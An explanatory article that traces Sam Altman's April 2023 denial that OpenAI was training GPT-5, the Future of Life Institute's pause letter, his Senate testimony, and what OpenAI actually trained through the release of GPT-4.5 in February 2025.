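# Sam Altman's April 2023 statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5

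## What Altman said at MIT, and the letter he was answering

On 13 April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that his company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and people expected its successor to be called GPT-5. Altman was responding to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

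### GPT-4, and what counts as training

The GPT models are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. OpenAI published the first in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022, ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023.

Such a model contains billions of numbers, which are set by training. A training run is one continuous computation that sets these numbers from data over weeks or months. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers and so makes them more likely. Training compute is the total amount of calculation across these stages, counted in floating-point operations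 (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step.

A company can therefore keep improving a model for a long time without a new pretraining run, for example by post-training it or connecting it to a search engine. "Training GPT-5" ordinarily meant carrying out the next big pretraining run, but a small run that tests a design for GPT-5 is also training, and outsiders cannot see which runs the company counts.

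### The pause letter and its missing parenthesis

The Future of Life Institute's two-page *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures.

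The institute also cited a recent OpenAI statement to support its case. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. The institute responded, "We agree. That point is now."

This final text does not mention GPT-5, but an earlier draft did. Wired's article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) quoted the demand with the parenthesis "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". On the evening of 29 March, Wired's editors added a note that an earlier draft of the letter had "contained an error". They did not say what the error was, but the parenthesis is the wording that disappeared. The institute explained two days later that the draft had circulated because people shared the embargoed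 letter on social media too early.

The belief behind the parenthesis was already some weeks old. On 10 February, before OpenAI had announced GPT-4, *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (Boughedda, 2023) quoted a research note from the bank Morgan Stanley. The bank's analysts thought that GPT-5 was "currently being trained on 25k GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI models, and valued this hardware at about $225 million. They used the claim about GPT-5, which they introduced with "we think", as a premise in estimating how much money Nvidia, the maker of the chips, stood to earn from chatbots.

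On 27 March, Siqi Chen (2023), a startup founder, wrote on Twitter that he had "been told that gpt5 is scheduled to complete training this december". He added that OpenAI expected the model to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, a system that can match people at almost any task. In a follow-up, Chen said there was no consensus inside OpenAI that GPT-5 would achieve AGI, but that "non zero people there" believed it would. He did not retract the December date. Digital Trends' *GPT-5 could soon change the world in one incredible way* repeated the claim to a wider audience.

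Neither source offered evidence that an outsider could check. The published letter is dated 22 March, five days before Chen's post, so the bank's note seems the more likely origin of the parenthesis, though the drafters may well have heard the rumour some other way.

OpenAI denied it at once. On 29 March, Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told Wired that the company was not currently training GPT-5, and Altman told the Wall Street Journal that training had not begun. When he said at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, he was repeating what the company had said two weeks earlier. He went further than Wong's denial by adding that it "won't for some time".

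### The answer to Lex Fridman

Altman spoke by video at an event on AI in business. Press reports of 14 April and a recording preserve most of what he said. ForkLog's *Sam Altman disputes reports that GPT-5 is being trained* embeds the recording under the title "Sam Altman and Lex Fridman Round 2". Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher at MIT, asked him what he thought of the letter.

Altman began by agreeing with some of the letter. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) quotes him as saying, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with." He offered GPT-4 as evidence. After training the model, OpenAI had spent more than six months studying its safety and reducing the risks it found before releasing it. (Gizmodo's reporter mistakenly described this as six months of training, since Wong had also told Wired that the work came after training.) Altman also accepted that the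 safety bar has to rise as capabilities grow.

Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the ..." and that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5 at the time. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, and "in that sense it was sort of silly". The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) reported this denial.

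Most headlines reported only the denial, but Altman also said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues that are important to address", which the letter had "totally left out". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, he called caution and increasing rigour "really important" but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

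Altman did not say what the other things were. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plugins, a feature OpenAI had announced in March that linked GPT-4 to outside services. That is a good guess. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) explained that plugins let GPT-4 run the code it wrote and take actions on a user's behalf, whereas before it could only produce text.

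Altman spoke on Thursday 13 April, but some later accounts give the date as Friday the 14th, when the articles appeared. Some also have him saying that OpenAI would not *release* GPT-5 for some time. If OpenAI ever made that promise, it kept it easily. All the reports from the time, however, describe a statement about training. The difference matters because anyone can check whether a model has been released, while training takes place inside a company's data centres, where it is hard for outsiders to check.

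### Whether the denial answers the letter

The denial was fair as a correction of fact, but it came two weeks after the institute had dropped the parenthesis, and Altman's own phrase, "an earlier version", shows that he knew this. He was calling a draft silly. The demand in the final text does not depend on GPT-5 being in training. It covers every laboratory and every system above GPT-4, including systems that nobody had yet begun to train.

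Altman could have made a stronger argument from the same fact. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) described the call as aimed at "a very small pool of actors" able to train at this scale. If OpenAI, the leading company among them, was not training a larger model and had no plans to, much of what the signatories wanted was happening anyway. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who signed the letter despite disagreeing with parts of it, had told Wired that people needed some experience of how these models "can be used and misused" before anyone raced to build the next one. A real delay of GPT-5 would have given Stone much of what he wanted.

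It would have been a delay at only one company, though. Google was preparing its own large model, Gemini, which in May The Decoder expected to become Google's most powerful system. Altman also didn't say how long "some time" was or attach any conditions to it, so OpenAI could have changed its plans the following week without breaking any commitment. And nobody outside the company could verify the claim. Gizmodo noted that when someone at the event asked whether OpenAI would stay transparent, Altman answered that it certainly planned to. A month earlier, the company had published a technical report on GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training data or training compute.

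Wired pointed out that the letter did not suggest how to check a pause. The Future of Life Institute made some proposals on 12 April, the day before Altman spoke, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper that it revised a week later. The paper recommended that governments monitor the use of compute in data centres, that large suppliers of chips and cloud computing check who their customers are, and that chips carry firmware able to alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. These measures would have taken far longer than six months to set up. In April 2023, a "verifiable" pause would have required laboratories to open their records to one another or to an auditor, which is more than Altman offered or the letter described.

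OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, as long as the pause the letter demanded, but it did that work on a finished model before releasing it. The institute wanted laboratories to wait before training the next model, because it believed they could not understand or reliably control what they were making. Altman, by contrast, told the MIT audience that putting systems out "deeply imperfect though they are" lets people experience them and learn their upsides and downsides, and that this was worth the embarrassment it sometimes caused. Six months of testing is a serious answer for someone who thinks the danger lies in release and that society learns through gradual release, but it hardly addresses a worry about training the next model.

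### "Technical nuance"

Altman never said which nuance he thought the letter lacked. The most natural candidate is the meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4", which the letter does not define. Power could mean test scores, size, or a particular dangerous capability, and a laboratory cannot know a model's test scores before training it.

The institute had answered this objection in its FAQ two weeks before the MIT event. It wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy for how powerful it is", so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This rule is workable because a laboratory must plan its compute before a run starts. Altman's complaint about missing nuance is a little odd, since OpenAI had named the same quantity in its own statement about limiting growth.

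The institute gave no number, however, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The policy paper therefore relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, which put it at roughly eight times that of the next-largest model and about seventy times that of GPT-3. Google or Anthropic, another developer of large models, could only have guessed whether a planned run would exceed the threshold. OpenAI had the least reason of any laboratory the letter addressed to find the threshold unclear, because it could check GPT-4's compute in its own records.

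The institute acknowledged in the same paper that better chips and algorithms reduce the resources needed for a given level of capability. A fixed compute threshold would therefore allow stronger models each year. It would also miss improvements to an existing model that need little new training, so Altman's remark about "other things on top of GPT-4" is a strong objection here. The institute had deliberately left such work out of the pause. Its FAQ states that the pause would not stop all research or affect systems already on the market, and the letter presents it as a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". A pause on larger training runs would not prevent any harm that GPT-4 could do only with plugins.

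"Totally left out" is still too strong. In the letter, the institute asked developers to refocus their research on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, but only in general terms, without mentioning tools. The policy paper of 12 April discusses plugins by name and warns that a ChatGPT able to order food or book travel widens the range of possible harms and makes it harder to decide who is liable for them.

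The Verge's reporter called Altman's denial "not a particularly meaningful statement" and blamed what he called the fallacy of version numbers, the assumption that numbered releases mark even steps in capability. Phone makers number their products for marketing, he argued, and AI companies can do the same. OpenAI might well release a GPT-4.5 first, as it had released GPT-3.5, and it was meanwhile extending GPT-4 by connecting it to the internet. He wanted the debate to focus on what systems can and cannot do.

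This is right about capability but somewhat unfair to the denial. Up to GPT-4, each new whole number had meant a much larger training run. If Cottier's estimate was close, GPT-4 took about seventy times more compute than GPT-3. A listener in April 2023 could therefore reasonably conclude from Altman's words that no run of the next size was under way, which was useful to know. But that inference depends on the pattern continuing, and Altman suggested at the same event that the age of giant models was ending. OpenAI alone would decide which model to call GPT-5, and it had not said what would qualify.

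## April 2023 to May 2024: what OpenAI trained in the meantime

On 16 May 2023, just under five weeks after the MIT event, Altman repeated the denial under oath at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. An IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the industry's methods, also testified. At MIT, Altman had not said how long "some time" was, but he told the senators that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months.

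### The answer to Senator Hawley

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, brought up the pause letter near the end of the hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said the letter called for a moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying it covered only "systems like GPT-5". Hawley then asked Altman, "Would you pause any further development for 6 months or longer?"

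Altman first talked, as he had at MIT, about OpenAI's long wait before releasing GPT-4. He then said, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and added, "We don't have plans to do it in the next 6 months." Those six months ended on 16 November 2023.

Altman's answer was much narrower than Hawley's question. Before a company commits to the full training run that should produce the model it releases, it plans the model, researches methods, and trains limited models in trial runs to see whether a design works. Hawley asked about all of this work, but Altman ruled out only the full run, and Hawley did not press him. The phrase "what will be GPT-5" does not cover experimental models that OpenAI never meant to release under that name, even one built to test a GPT-5 design. And "don't have plans" describes what the company intended in May. It could have changed its plans in June without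 making the statement dishonest.

Altman's individual word choices shouldn't be read too closely, though, because he used "training" loosely at the same hearing. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that the current version of GPT-4 had "ended training in 2021". He almost certainly meant that its training data ended that year, since The Information, a technology news site, later reported that OpenAI completed the model in 2022.

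"We don't see reasons to not train a new one," Altman told Hawley, so he was not offering the delay as a concession to the letter. He expected that OpenAI would some day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, but it had not found anything like that yet. He also doubted that a fixed-length pause would help, because nobody knew what would happen when it ended. He wanted audits, red teaming (testers deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass "before training", and this last demand went further than anything he had said at MIT.

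Altman also supplied some of the technical nuance he had found missing from the letter when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him which systems should need a government licence. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest rule, though regulators would have to move it, perhaps downwards as algorithms improved. This is close to what the Future of Life Institute had proposed. He preferred thresholds based on capability, which he thought harder to define but more accurate, and suggested one for models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and another for models that could help create novel biological agents. A capability threshold would cover GPT-4 if it became dangerous only with plugins, but it is less useful before a training run, when there is no model to test.

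### From "nowhere close" to working on it

In June 2023, Altman told an Economic Times event in India that there was "a lot of work to do before GPT-5" and that "We are nowhere close to it," The Decoder reported. According to its summary, OpenAI was looking at new ideas that it thought the model needed but was not yet ready to start concrete work. Altman mentioned safety audits and gave no timetable. If the summary is fair, this was his broadest denial. It would allow for research into ideas, but it is hard to reconcile with a trial run.

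On 18 July OpenAI applied to register "GPT-5" as a trademark in the United States. The application is at most evidence of planning, because American law lets a company apply for a name it only intends to use. OpenAI also had good reason to hurry, since the press had been writing about "GPT-5" for months and somebody else might have filed first.

By the autumn, OpenAI's executives were talking about GPT-5 as a coming product. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project*, reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had warned in October that GPT-5 might still make things up, as GPT-4 did. On 13 November, the Financial Times published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, but he spoke of its training as still to come. He would not give a release date and said it was technically hard to predict how the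 model would improve on GPT-4 (summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans*, 2023).

"Working on GPT-5" is compatible with the denial Altman gave the Senate, though it can sound like a reversal of his earlier denials. Planning, research, the search for data and trial runs would all count as work on a model. The six months he had given Hawley ended three days after the interview appeared, and no public evidence suggests that OpenAI started a full training run in those three days.

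There is a little support from outside the company. In remarks dated 2 November 2023, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said that OpenAI "haven't really even started training GPT-5" and blamed production problems at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The official gave no source, but may have known more than the newspapers did because DARPA was then running a cybersecurity competition with OpenAI and other AI companies.

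### Arrakis

The awkward evidence concerns Arrakis, a model OpenAI named after the desert planet in *Dune*. The public knows about it from journalists citing people close to OpenAI, and the two main accounts are not very consistent with each other.

The Information published the first account in October 2023. It reported that OpenAI's engineers began work on Arrakis in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became famous, when GPT-4 was already complete and waiting for release. Arrakis was meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. A quick success would also show Microsoft, which was finishing negotiations over a $10 billion investment, how fast OpenAI could produce one large model after another. Arrakis ran less efficiently than the company had expected, and by mid-2023 OpenAI had dropped the launch. Some Microsoft executives were disappointed, according to Meyer's summary of the report.

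The Wall Street Journal gave a different account in December 2024, in a report on the troubles of Orion, OpenAI's internal name for the model it meant to release as GPT-5. It reported that OpenAI started a training run in mid-2023 that doubled as a test of a proposed new design for Orion. The run was slow, which suggested that a larger one would take an extremely long time and cost far too much. The results of this project, which the Journal also calls Arrakis, showed that GPT-5 would be harder to make than the company had hoped.

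The difference in purpose is fairly easy to explain. A design that makes a model cheaper to run is also attractive for a much larger successor, whose running costs would otherwise be enormous, and "doubled as" implies that the run had another purpose too. The dates are harder to reconcile, because The Information reports that OpenAI had given up by about the time the Journal says it started. Both can be right only if engineers spent months preparing, began the main run in late spring or early summer, and saw it fail within weeks. Or the Journal's sources, recalling events a year and a half later, may have been off by a month or two. The Information is probably more reliable on the dates, since it reported within months of the events, though the Journal knew what became of Orion and may understand better what the design was for.

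If The Information is right, OpenAI was already working on Arrakis, a model meant to run ChatGPT more cheaply, when Altman spoke at MIT. He could truthfully say that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but it would be wrong to infer that the company had no new large model in development.

If the Journal is right, the run had not begun in April, so "we are not" was true. "Won't for some time" is harder to defend, because within two or three months the company would be testing a design for GPT-5 on a real training run. Combining the accounts in the way least favourable to Altman would mean that OpenAI was already working in April on the model that would test GPT-5's design, but even then that model was not GPT-5.

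Arrakis is harder to reconcile with Altman's later statement to the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for six months, a period that includes the middle of 2023. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the Journal as reporting "at least two large training runs" intended to make Orion smarter. The Journal's chronology clearly describes only one full-scale run, which came in 2024, so Arrakis may well be the other. If so, OpenAI carried out a large run for the GPT-5 project during those six months. Altman's wording gives him a defence, because the Journal treats Arrakis as a warning about a larger run still to come, and a preliminary run of that kind is not training "what will be GPT-5".

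This defence is rather too convenient, because OpenAI had not decided in advance which model would be called GPT-5. The Journal reported, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that executives would decide whether a model was smart enough for the name largely on "gut feelings". So in mid-2023 nobody inside or outside the company could have proved whether a particular training run would produce GPT-5.

The June remark is the hardest to reconcile with later reporting. According to the Journal, OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 since it released GPT-4 in March 2023. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* repeats a vaguer figure from the same report, that GPT-5 had been in development for more than 18 months by 20 December 2024, which still puts the start no later than June 2023. Altman told his Indian audience at about that time that concrete work could not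 yet begin. Perhaps by "work" he meant something close to the full training run. OpenAI was certainly "nowhere close" to a finished GPT-5.

### Chips, cost and data

The best-documented reason OpenAI had not started training GPT-5 is that it did not have enough chips. Altman volunteered this at the Senate hearing when Ossoff worried about products that try to keep children's attention: "We're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better."

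He was more specific a week or so later at a private meeting in London with about 20 developers and start-up founders. Raza Habib, who ran the AI company Humanloop, published notes of the meeting and then took them down at OpenAI's request, but an internet archive had kept a copy. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) reports that, according to the notes, the shortage was making OpenAI's services slower and less reliable and delaying features it had already announced.

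One of these was a longer context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Most GPT-4 customers had a window of 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), and few had received the promised 32,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI roadmap suffers from GPU shortage* explained that a longer window is expensive because the calculation that relates each token to the others grows with the square of the window's length. A window four times as long needs sixteen times as much of that calculation.

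A company in this position has to choose between serving customers and training models, since both use the same kinds of chip. Altman's priorities for 2023 and 2024, as Kahn lists them from the notes, were all about GPT-4, and neither year's list included GPT-5. In 2023, OpenAI wanted to make GPT-4 faster and cheaper, lengthen its context window, let customers adapt it more easily and give it a memory of past conversations. In 2024, it planned to bring GPT-4's handling of images to more users.

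According to the notes, Altman also corrected an impression he had left in April, that the age of giant models was over. He told the developers that OpenAI would keep making larger models, but only two or three times the size of GPT-4. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so a model three times larger, trained on three times as much text, would need about nine times the compute. That would still be a large run, but the increase is much smaller than the seventyfold one Cottier estimated between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

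In *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?*, Marcus admitted that Altman's answer at the hearing had surprised him and considered possible explanations. He set aside a shortage of cash, because a company that had just raised $10 billion could afford even a $500 million training run. He took more seriously the idea that OpenAI had seen how expensive the model would be to train or run. The later Arrakis reports were about these same costs.

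By November the chip shortage was easing. Altman told the Financial Times that there was still a "brutal crunch", but OpenAI had begun to receive Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $40,000 each, and expected more before the end of the year. He also described a shortage of data. SiliconANGLE reported that GPT-5 would need more data than its predecessors, and that OpenAI planned to combine public sources with material from other organisations, which it had begun asking for the week before.

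The Journal later reported that OpenAI's researchers had come to think the public internet did not hold enough good, varied material, and that the company was paying people to write new code and solve math problems as training data for Orion. Slashdot quotes the newspaper's estimate that a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. GPT-4 was trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of about four tokens to three words, those thousand people would take more than 5,000 years to write that much, so commissioned work could improve a training set but could not supply most of it.

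For April and May 2023, the chip shortage is the more convincing explanation. Altman was talking about it at the time and had little to gain by doing so, as the withdrawal of Habib's notes suggests. He did not mention the worry about data publicly until November. Safety may have played some part, since while in India he mentioned audits, but he had told the Senate that he saw no danger that would stop OpenAI from training its next model.

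In response to the London notes, Analytics India Magazine correctly predicted that GPT-5 was not coming soon, "not even in 2024", and gave six reasons, with the lack of chips first. Siqi Chen, who had heard that training would finish in December 2023, was badly wrong, as OpenAI was still looking for data in November. Microsoft, which had far better access than either, had expected the model around the middle of 2024, according to PYMNTS.

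### The runs of early 2024

After Arrakis, OpenAI's researchers adjusted Orion's design and collected better data. In the first months of 2024, the Journal reported, they launched a couple of small trial runs to build confidence, and by May they thought they were ready for a large one. The trial runs came after the six-month period Altman had given the Senate.

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", a model at the limit of what AI could then do. The announcement came 411 days after Altman's statement at MIT and more than a year after the Senate hearing. Training had begun somewhat earlier, but "recently" doesn't give an exact date. Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* noted that comments from OpenAI and Microsoft had already suggested training was under way. Murati had told Axios earlier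 in May to expect a successor to GPT-4 later that year. The week before the announcement, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had compared GPT-4 to an orca and the new model to a giant whale.

OpenAI announced the training run in one sentence of a post about its board's new safety and security committee. Altman was one of the four directors on the committee, whose first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing the company's safeguards. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on long-term safety, had just resigned, and Leike had publicly criticised the company's support for their team. A year earlier, Altman had told Hawley that the important thing was the standards a model had to pass before training. OpenAI already had some safeguards, but the new committee began reviewing them after the run had started.

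OpenAI did not call the new model GPT-5.

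## May 2024 to February 2025: GPT-4o, o1 and the model meant to be GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4o, another newly trained model that kept the number 4, on 13 May 2024, two weeks before it announced that run. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model can take in and produce text, images and sound.

### GPT-4o

Until then, ChatGPT's voice feature had chained three models together. One turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. GPT-4 received only a transcript, without the tone of voice or background noise, and it could not laugh or sing. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes GPT-4o as a single network trained to handle text, images and sound together. The average wait for a spoken reply fell from 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 to 0.32 seconds, which is about how long people take to reply in conversation.

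For developers, GPT-4o ran twice as fast and cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had introduced in late 2023. It only matched Turbo on English text and code, but OpenAI reported record scores for other languages, images and sound. It also splits text in many languages into fewer tokens, which makes that text cheaper to process. A sample sentence in Gujarati takes 33 tokens instead of 145.

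The pause letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI called GPT-4o "a GPT-4 level model". Campus Technology's *OpenAI Rolls Out Next Evolution of ChatGPT* (2024) quotes Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, as saying that it "brings GPT-4-level intelligence to everyone", including free users. That is fair for text but less so for sound, where GPT-4o could do things that GPT-4 could not. Training compute, the Future of Life Institute's preferred measure, can't settle whether GPT-4o was more powerful than GPT-4, because the announcement gives no figure for it. GPT-4o's speed and price suggest a smaller network, but training a small network on more data can take as much compute as training a large one.

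OpenAI tested GPT-4o for dangerous abilities throughout its training, which is closer to what the institute wanted than the six months it spent working on GPT-4 after training it. More than 70 outside experts looked for risks, and the company held back spoken output at launch. OpenAI also said it was "still just scratching the surface of exploring what the model can do", a statement that could be cited in support of the letter.

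OpenAI did not say in its announcement when it trained GPT-4o, but at least some of the training probably took place in the 13 months after Altman spoke at MIT. If so, anyone who took "not training GPT-5" to mean "not training a new flagship model" was wrong. The reports about Arrakis had already suggested this, but GPT-4o is firmer evidence because OpenAI put it on sale.

### o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI calls these steps a chain of thought.

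Earlier models could also write out steps, but pretraining had mostly taught them to imitate steps that people had written. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts. In outline, the model tries many times to solve a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a math problem, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that reached the right answer more likely. After enough rounds, the model more often splits a hard step into easier ones, corrects its mistakes, or drops an approach that is failing. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes these habits but gives few details of the training.

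The same post has two charts in which o1's scores on a math exam rise steadily, one with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other with the compute spent on answering. The second result was the newer idea for most readers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can do very little on a hard problem if it has to answer at once. If it first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, it can build on earlier results, much as a person uses scratch paper, and go back to check its work. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further step up in the score requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

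Another way to use more compute on a question is to run the model many times and take the most common answer, since wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. OpenAI reported its scores with and without this method.

The math exam was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question test for the strongest high-school students in the United States. With one attempt at each question, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised these scores to 13.4% and 83.3%. (OpenAI gives GPT-4o's average as 12% in the body of the post, but 9.3% in the appendix, and used 9.3% again in 2025.) On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt, or 56.1% and 78.0% with 64 answers. o1 also outscored the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited to take the test.

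Giving GPT-4o sixty-four attempts at the math exam improved its score only a little, so extra compute at answering time does not help much unless the model has learned how to use it.

OpenAI first released a different version to the public that day, o1-preview. It scored 44.6% on the AIME and 73.3% on GPQA, and on some writing tasks OpenAI's testers did not prefer it to GPT-4o. It was still a large advance. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* put the o1 models well ahead of every other language model then on the market and described difficulty inventing puzzles that they couldn't solve.

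o1 was therefore more powerful than GPT-4 at math and science in any ordinary sense. A rule based on training compute is also awkward to apply to it. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used to train o1, so nobody outside the company can say whether the amount exceeded GPT-4's, and such a rule does not count the computation a model does while answering.

### "Maybe we'll call this GPT5 or whatever"

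On the day of the release, Altman spoke to about 1,000 students at the University of Michigan, according to Michigan Engineering's *Altman to U-M students* (2024). The interviewer asked how o1 compared with the best earlier models. Sozai's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses the future of generative AI*, a machine transcript of the university's video, has Altman replying that OpenAI had thought at one point, "it doesn't fit perfectly, but maybe we'll call this GPT5 or whatever". He said it had instead started a new numbering series because o1 was "a new paradigm", good at different things from the GPT series and slow on hard problems. Six days later, Altman compared o1 to GPT-2 and told an audience to expect improvements like those from GPT-2 to GPT-4, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024).

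The remark is offhand and doesn't show how seriously anyone at OpenAI took the idea. But it is Altman's own account, on video, and the timing of the work it describes makes his April 2023 statement harder to interpret than the Orion story does.

Altman told the students that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 on 2 August 2022, as far as he remembered. He said OpenAI then wanted to know whether it could teach models to reason "on top of it", and several teams began working on this. They had called the project Strawberry "for the last two years". Taken literally, that means the project began in the autumn of 2022. So when Altman spoke at MIT, OpenAI was probably some months into the research behind a model that it later considered calling GPT-5.

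The "other things on top of GPT-4" that he mentioned at MIT may therefore have included reasoning as well as plugins.

This is further evidence that OpenAI had not yet decided which model would be GPT-5. It does not make the denial false, because Altman described teams trying different ideas, most of which failed, rather than a training run for the next flagship.

### Orion's large run

OpenAI reportedly built Orion to be GPT-5. The fullest account of its training is Seetharaman's (2024) Wall Street Journal report, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, which also described Arrakis. The report relies on unnamed people close to the project. OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment, according to Techzine's *Too little data in the world to fuel GPT-5*.

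After the trial runs of early 2024, OpenAI's researchers started the large run in May and expected it to last until November. During the run, they found that the training data was less varied than they had thought, which threatened to limit how much Orion could learn. The smaller runs had not exposed the problem. Seetharaman doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a small run uses only a sample of the data and trains a network that can still learn plenty from it. Repetitive data does more harm when a much larger network has already learned the common patterns and needs new material to improve.

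The researchers had already spent too much time and money to start again, so they looked for more varied data and added it during the run. In December 2024 the newspaper could not tell whether this had worked. It put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars, based on public and private estimates. A run on that schedule could not have produced the model by mid-2024, when Microsoft had expected it.

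The results had begun to leak in November. The Information reported that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training, according to Gülen's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024). The remaining 80% seems to have brought less improvement than OpenAI hoped. Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* cites unnamed employees who judged Orion's improvement over GPT-4 "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3, and who said Orion was not reliably better at coding.

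By then Altman was playing the model down. He said OpenAI would release nothing called GPT-5 in 2024, and The Information quotes him as saying "we are prioritizing shipping o1 and its successors", because limited computing power made it hard to launch many things at once. The same article suggested that OpenAI might build reasoning into Orion, the intended GPT-5, and sell it under an "o" name. Within the same period of about two months, Altman also disclosed that o1 might have become GPT-5.

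OpenAI staff later confirmed some of this. In a company video of April 2025, which Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises and quotes, members of the team said they had started the project "basically two years ago or so" and had worked on it for about a year before training began. That would put the start of the project around April 2023, the month of Altman's statement, and the start of training around the spring of 2024. These dates fit well with the newspaper's date for the large run, but less well with Altman's "nowhere close" remark of June 2023.

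The team also described trial runs, mid-training changes, some of which helped more than expected, and a bug in PyTorch, a widely used software library, that had caused several apparently unrelated faults. No one in the quoted passages mentions a lack of variety in the data, but one speaker's remark that OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce" supports the broader point about data. Altman had complained mainly about a shortage of chips in 2023, but by 2025 a bigger model was limited more by how much it could learn from the available text.

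### The release of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman had confirmed earlier that month that the two were the same model. The evidence that OpenAI originally intended it to be GPT-5 is weaker, though there is a fair amount of it. Sources for the Journal and The Information said so, as did two former employees who spoke to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model "our largest and best model for chat yet" and credited its improvement to more compute and data, along with changes to its design. On a test of short factual questions, GPT‑4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of request.

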